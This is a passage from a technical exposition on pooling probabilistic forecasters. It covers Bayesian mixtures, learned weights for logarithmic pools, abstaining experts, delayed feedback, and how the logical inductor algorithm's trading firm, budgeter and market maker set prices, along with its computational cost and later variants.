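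Changing the weights repairs several failures of fixed pools. A bad expert can no longer keep the price low forever. If one expert's total loss on an infinite sequence of sentences is finite, then the mixture's is too, so its prices approach \$1 for true sentences and \$0 for false ones. This holds even if that expert starts with 1% of the weight, which adds at most $\ln100\approx4.6$ to the mixture's loss.

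The mixture also satisfies reflection if its experts are coherent and update by conditioning, because new evidence moves weight towards the experts who expected it. The Acme board would have turned down the second bet if it had reweighted its factions this way.

A mixture can learn something that none of its experts learns. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The bettors started with equal wealth, and each had a fixed probability chosen at random between 0 and 1. Because these probabilities never changed, the market could learn only through wealth moving between bettors. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then bettors with probabilities near 2/3 held most of the wealth.

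Cautious betting changes this result. A gambler who bets only a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount acts exactly like a full Kelly bettor who believes $\lambda p_i+(1-\lambda)p$, a weighted average of the gambler's own probability $p_i$ and the market's probability $p$. When the bettors in the simulation used $\lambda=0.2$, the price depended more on recent rounds and kept swinging while the observed frequency settled down. If such swings never die out, a trader can buy low and sell high forever.

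### What better weights can't supply

Suppose a program supplies an endless list of theorems and every expert gives each new one a probability of 0.5 until its proof arrives. The factor $p_i/p$ is always 1, so the weights never change and the mixture prices every new theorem at 50 cents. The mixture does exactly as well as its best expert, so it satisfies its loss bound. A trader that buys these shares one at a time can still exploit it, because none of the experts has noticed that every sentence on the list gets proved.

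A longer list of experts would help. The bound also holds for an infinite list with starting weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the mixture's loss then exceeds expert $i$'s by at most $i\ln2$. If the list contains every efficient forecasting program, one of them identifies the theorems and prices them near \$1, and the mixture eventually follows it. Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction has this form, with programs as the experts and more weight on the shorter ones.

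Reweighting also fails to fix the case of the two calibrated experts who take turns reading labels and say 0.5 when it isn't their turn. Both have an average log loss of about 0.51 per sentence over time, while always following the informed expert would give an average loss of about 0.33. The mixture can't predict whose turn it is. Its weights drift at random, and most of the time one expert has nearly all of the weight, so the price is about right on that expert's turns and about 50 cents on the other's.

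### Learned weights for logarithmic pools

Learning the weights of a logarithmic pool is harder, because one expert's extreme mistake can ruin the pooled forecast. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give an example with two experts and $T$ rounds. In the first round, one expert must have at least half the weight. An adversary makes that expert give a probability of $e^{-T}$ to the outcome that then happens, while the other expert gives it 1/2. With equal weights, the pooled probability is about $e^{-T/2}$, so the log loss is about $T/2$. The second expert is always right after that, so the algorithm cannot make up the difference. Over 100 rounds, it loses about 50, while the better expert loses 0.69. A linear pool with the same weights would have given the outcome a probability of at least 0.25 and lost at most 1.39 in the first round.

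Neyman and Roughgarden get round this by requiring calibrated experts. In each round:

1. The algorithm announces its weights.
2. An adversary who has seen them chooses how likely each combination of forecasts and outcome is, subject to every expert being calibrated.
3. Chance picks the forecasts and the outcome, and the algorithm suffers the log loss of the joint logarithmic pool with its announced weights.

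A calibrated expert may still give an outcome a probability of one in a million, but such outcomes happen only one time in a million, so the disaster in the example is very rare. The adversary can still choose how the experts' errors are related. The result also holds if the experts are only roughly calibrated, as long as none understates a probability by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm has to choose its weights before it sees the forecasts, because otherwise it could pick weights that produce almost any number. For example, if two experts say 90% and 50%, a logarithmic pool that gives the first a weight of 39% returns 70%, the same as an equally weighted linear pool.

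The algorithm is a version of *online mirror descent*. It starts with equal weights and, after each round, shifts them slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If $L^t(w)$ is the loss in round $t$ with weights $w$, the new weights satisfy

$$\nabla R(w^{t+1})=\nabla R(w^t)-\eta\,\nabla L^t(w^t),\qquad R(w)=-\frac1\alpha\sum_iw_i^{\alpha},$$

subject to the weights summing to 1. Here $\alpha$ is any number between 0 and 1/2, and the step size $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T\ln T}$. The function $R$ makes small weights move in small steps. In the unlikely event that a weight becomes very small, the algorithm also reduces the step size.

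*Regret* is the difference between the algorithm's total loss and the loss of the best fixed weights, which somebody could identify only afterwards. For $m$ experts and $n$ possible outcomes, the expected regret is at most of the order of

$$m^{(3-\alpha)/2}\,n\sqrt{T\log T}.$$

The regret per round therefore tends to zero. The best weighted pool is a stronger standard of comparison than the best single expert, since it may beat all its members. The problem is easier for linear pools, for which Neyman and Roughgarden cite algorithms whose regret under log loss grows only like $\log T$, with no assumption about calibration.

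But regret still compares the algorithm with a fixed pool. For the two experts who take turns reading labels, the best fixed weights are equal. An algorithm that always used equal weights would have no regret, but its prices would be as exploitable as before.

Low average regret also allows an unlimited number of mistakes. Suppose a pool prices every new theorem at \$1, except on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it prices them at 50 cents. Its total loss after $T$ days is about $0.69\sqrt T$, so its average loss tends to zero. A trader that buys only on those days, and holds one unproven share at a time, still gains 50 cents on each share, so its total gain grows without limit. An inductor's guarantee is stricter because it requires every such series of gains to end.

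### Experts who may abstain

The two experts who take turns wouldn't need clever weighting if each stayed silent when they hadn't read the label. In 1997, Freund and co-authors studied experts who sometimes stay silent and called them *specialists*. The Bayesian mixture needs only a small change to include them. The pool averages the probabilities of the experts who speak, weighting each expert by their share of the speakers' total weight. After the outcome, it updates only those experts' weights.

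The weights still sum to 1, so the earlier proof applies to the rounds in which expert $i$ speaks. In those rounds, the mixture's total loss exceeds expert $i$'s by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$. An expert who knows about one narrow subject can now improve the pool's prices on it without losing weight for not knowing about other subjects. In the label example, the price is always 90 or 10 cents, and the pool is calibrated.

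Experts need to be able to abstain even when the list includes every possible program. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes such a sequence, constructed by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, on which Solomonoff's predictor never fully learns the rule for the even bits. Infinitely often, the probability it gives to the correct even bit is below 1 by at least some fixed amount. Its experts must all predict the odd bits too, which no program can do correctly.

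When an expert abstains, one can treat its forecast $p_i$ as equal to the pool's forecast $p$. The factor $p_i/p$ is then 1 and the expert's weight doesn't change, so this gives the same prices and weights as the rule for specialists. This requires the experts to have access to the pooled forecast, which forecasters in an ordinary pool don't have.

### Late feedback

All these methods adjust the weights after each outcome and before the next forecast. In mathematics, the proof that settles a forecast may come much later, and the delays may keep growing. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) show in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* that regret is a misleading measure under such delays.

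In one example, forecasters predict a series of fair coin flips. They must predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they learn how a coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecast is always 0.5, which has a squared error of 1/4 each time. A "gambler" always gives heads a probability of 1. If the fourth coin lands heads, then after 1,111 predictions the total error of a forecaster who always says 0.5 is about 278, while the gambler's is at most 111, even if the first three coins all landed tails. The gambler then looks far better than someone who made the best possible forecasts, but will look far worse if the fifth coin lands tails.

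With a second gambler who always says tails, no forecaster's average regret can tend to zero. To avoid high regret against both gamblers, a forecaster would have to give the actual outcome of every coin a probability above 0.5, which no forecaster can do forever if the coins are fair. Each time it fails, its regret reaches at least 15% of the number of predictions so far. The blocks of equivalent sentences in `clusters` make an inductor's measured calibration fluctuate in the same way.

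Giving later predictions less importance would make each coin count about equally. That would work for these coins, but not if the numbers of repetitions grew much faster. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead propose an algorithm called EvOp, which compares forecasters in pairs. For each pair, it picks a prediction on which the two clearly disagree and waits for the outcome before picking another, so a gambler can't win a thousand comparisons with one lucky guess. Each forecaster's score is its worst result against any rival, adjusted for its place on the list. EvOp follows the forecaster with the best score among those that don't abstain.

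The list of forecasters can be infinite. If one of them gives the best possible probabilities on some series of questions, and all the answers eventually arrive, EvOp's errors on that series converge to that forecaster's. But the theorem does not cover a series on which every forecaster is slightly wrong, and the bounds on how long EvOp takes are, in the paper's words, "very, very weak". The paper's main theorem also concerns outcomes with true probabilities, like the coins, so it need not define the right probability for a digit of π.

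Waiting for feedback doesn't help with sentences that the theory leaves undecided, because there will never be any. If a pool prices an undecidable $\phi$ lower than "not not $\phi$", no outcome will ever reduce any expert's weight, though a trader can profit from the gap. To correct such errors, the experts must be able to bet against the pool's prices without having an opinion about $\phi$.

### How a logical inductor combines traders

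According to Garrabrant and colleagues, one of the main differences between logical inductors and ordinary ways of combining experts is that a trader doesn't need a model of the world. For example, a trader can correct the prices of $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" when they don't sum to \$1, without using any other information. The paper's algorithm combines every efficiently computable trader and has three parts, called `TradingFirm`, `Budgeter` and `MarketMaker`.

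The algorithm first lists the traders. No program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid set of orders by then, those are the trader's orders, and otherwise the trader does nothing that day. The resulting list contains all the efficiently computable traders and no others. The $k$-th trader starts on day $k$, so only finitely many trade on any one day.

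Many of these traders take unlimited risks. `Budgeter` gives a trader a budget of $b$ dollars and scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than that in any plausible world. Suppose a trader with a \$10 budget is down \$6 in some plausible world and places an order that could lose another \$8 there. It has \$4 left in that world, so `Budgeter` halves the order, or reduces it further if another plausible world requires this. If the trader would never have lost as much as $b$ dollars, `Budgeter` does not change its orders.

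Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a given trader needs. `TradingFirm` therefore uses a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget and adds up all their orders:

$$\text{firm's orders}=\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\times(\text{orders of trader }k\text{ with budget }b).$$

The algorithm can compute the infinite sum over budgets because all the copies with large enough budgets place identical orders, which it can add up in one step. A copy with budget $b$ can lose at most $b$ dollars, so the whole firm can lose at most $\sum_{k,b}2^{-k-b}b=2$ dollars.

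If any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the firm does too. The trader's losses have some limit, so one of its copies has a large enough budget to trade freely. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains, and all the other copies together can cost it at most \$2. For trader 10 with a \$5 budget, the fraction is $2^{-15}$, or about 1/33,000, but even a fraction this small of an unlimited gain is unlimited. The algorithm therefore has to protect its prices against only the firm.

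### Finding the prices

`MarketMaker` receives the firm's orders as a function of the day's prices, before those prices are set. It has to find prices at which the orders can't make money. To prove that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting prices. The rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. It then sets any result above 1 to 1 and any result below 0 to 0.

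The firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the rule does too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous rule that takes points of a cube to points of the same cube leaves at least one point where it is. At such a point, each sentence's price must satisfy one of three conditions:

- The firm places no order for the sentence.
- The firm buys it, and the price is already \$1.
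- The firm sells it, and the price is already \$0.

None of these can make a profit, since a share is never worth more than \$1 or less than nothing.

With only one sentence, the price is easy to calculate. If the firm would buy $3(0.7-p)$ shares at price $p$, it buys below 70 cents and sells above, so the price is 70 cents and the firm doesn't trade. If it would buy $2-p$ shares, it buys at every possible price, so the price is \$1. With many sentences, the order for each may depend on the prices of all the others, and finding a fixed point requires a search.

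The exact fixed point may include irrational prices, but an approximation is enough. `MarketMaker` tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm's orders for day $n$ gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in every world. It can check this because the orders involve only finitely many sentences, which can be true or false in finitely many combinations. Any sentence not in the day's orders gets a price of 0. Over all days, the firm gains less than $1/2+1/4+1/8+\dots=1$ dollar. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficiently computable trader.

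These figures also limit what each trader can win from this algorithm. The firm gains at most \$1, and all the other copies together lose at most \$2, so trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars gains at most $3\times2^{k+b}$ dollars from day $k$ on. With a \$5 budget, the limit is about \$98,000 for trader 10 and about $10^{32}$ dollars for trader 100. This resembles the bound for the Bayesian mixture, in which a Kelly bettor who starts with a fraction $w_i$ of the money can multiply it by at most $1/w_i$. In both cases, a larger starting weight means a tighter limit.

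The algorithm deals with the earlier failures because its list includes a trader for each. One trader buys shares in the endless sequence of theorems whenever they cost less than 99 cents, so the price can't stay at 50 cents, even if no forecaster expects the theorems to be true. Another buys low and sells high if a price keeps swinging. Prices can move outside the range of any panel's opinions, which no weighted average can do. The algorithm also accounts for sentences about its own prices, because `MarketMaker` checks how the traders would react to each possible price before setting one.

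### What it costs to compute

The running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the possible prices, but any version of the search is far too slow to be practical. Suppose the day's orders mention only ten sentences and prices in whole cents are accurate enough. `MarketMaker` then has about $10^{20}$ possible price lists to search, and it has to test each one it tries against 1,024 combinations of true and false. Each extra sentence multiplies the number of price lists by 101 and doubles the number of combinations, and the permitted error halves every day. `Budgeter` also has to examine combinations of truth values to find out which worlds are still plausible.

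A faster search wouldn't provide a useful convergence rate, because the undecidability of arithmetic rules one out for every logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues list "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" as shortcomings. They add that nobody can direct the algorithm's effort. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't make it concentrate on relevant sentences.

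A Bayesian mixture of three experts, by comparison, needs a few multiplications per sentence, and its loss bound applies from the first day.

### Variants with other guarantees

Some later work keeps the market but aims at a different guarantee. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) studies predictions of a stream of observations. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions. For example, the set of every distribution under which even bits repeat odd ones leaves the odd bits unconstrained. Kosoy's forecasts are the prices in a market where a countable set of gamblers bet on behalf of such models. As Kusum summarises the main theorem, for any countable list of incomplete models that meets certain conditions, the forecasts converge with probability 1 to agreement with whichever models on the list are correct. The theorem therefore gives the abstaining experts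 a guarantee even when nobody can describe the whole process that produces the data.

Kusum uses a Bayesian mixture to obtain a similar result with a bound on the errors. The experts are programs with access to a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, which prevents a program from contradicting the oracle's prediction about it. The oracle lets an expert use the mixture's forecasts wherever it has no forecast of its own.

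Suppose a correct partial rule says that the probability of the next bit lies in some interval. The expected number of times that the mixture's forecast lies more than $\varepsilon$ outside the interval is at most

$$\frac{(K+C)\ln2}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule and $C$ is a constant. If $K+C$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, this is about 3,500. Logical inductors have no comparable bound.

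Kusum's mixture also has a stronger form of calibration. Its bias converges to zero on every sequence, provided the selected forecasts have unlimited total weight. An inductor's bias is only guaranteed to keep returning to zero, unless feedback arrives in time. One reason for the difference is that the mixture receives each bit before predicting the next, so the long blocks of unsettled sentences in `clusters` can't arise. The mixture also differs in using an oracle. No ordinary program can compute its forecasts, though for a suitable choice of oracle a program can produce guesses that converge to them.

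*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) reduces the computation needed by requiring good decisions instead of prices for every sentence. In each round, an agent faces a choice, and hypotheses compete in an auction to determine it. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises from that option. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward the option produces. A hypothesis can't bid more money than it has, so one that keeps promising too much runs out. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance over time, so it can bid again.

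An auction needs much less computation than `MarketMaker` because it only has to find the highest bid, whereas `MarketMaker` has to search for prices that balance all the orders at once. If the hypotheses need about $t^2$ steps in round $t$, for example, the agent needs about $t^2$ steps multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The factor can't be removed completely, because an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit can't itself run within that limit.
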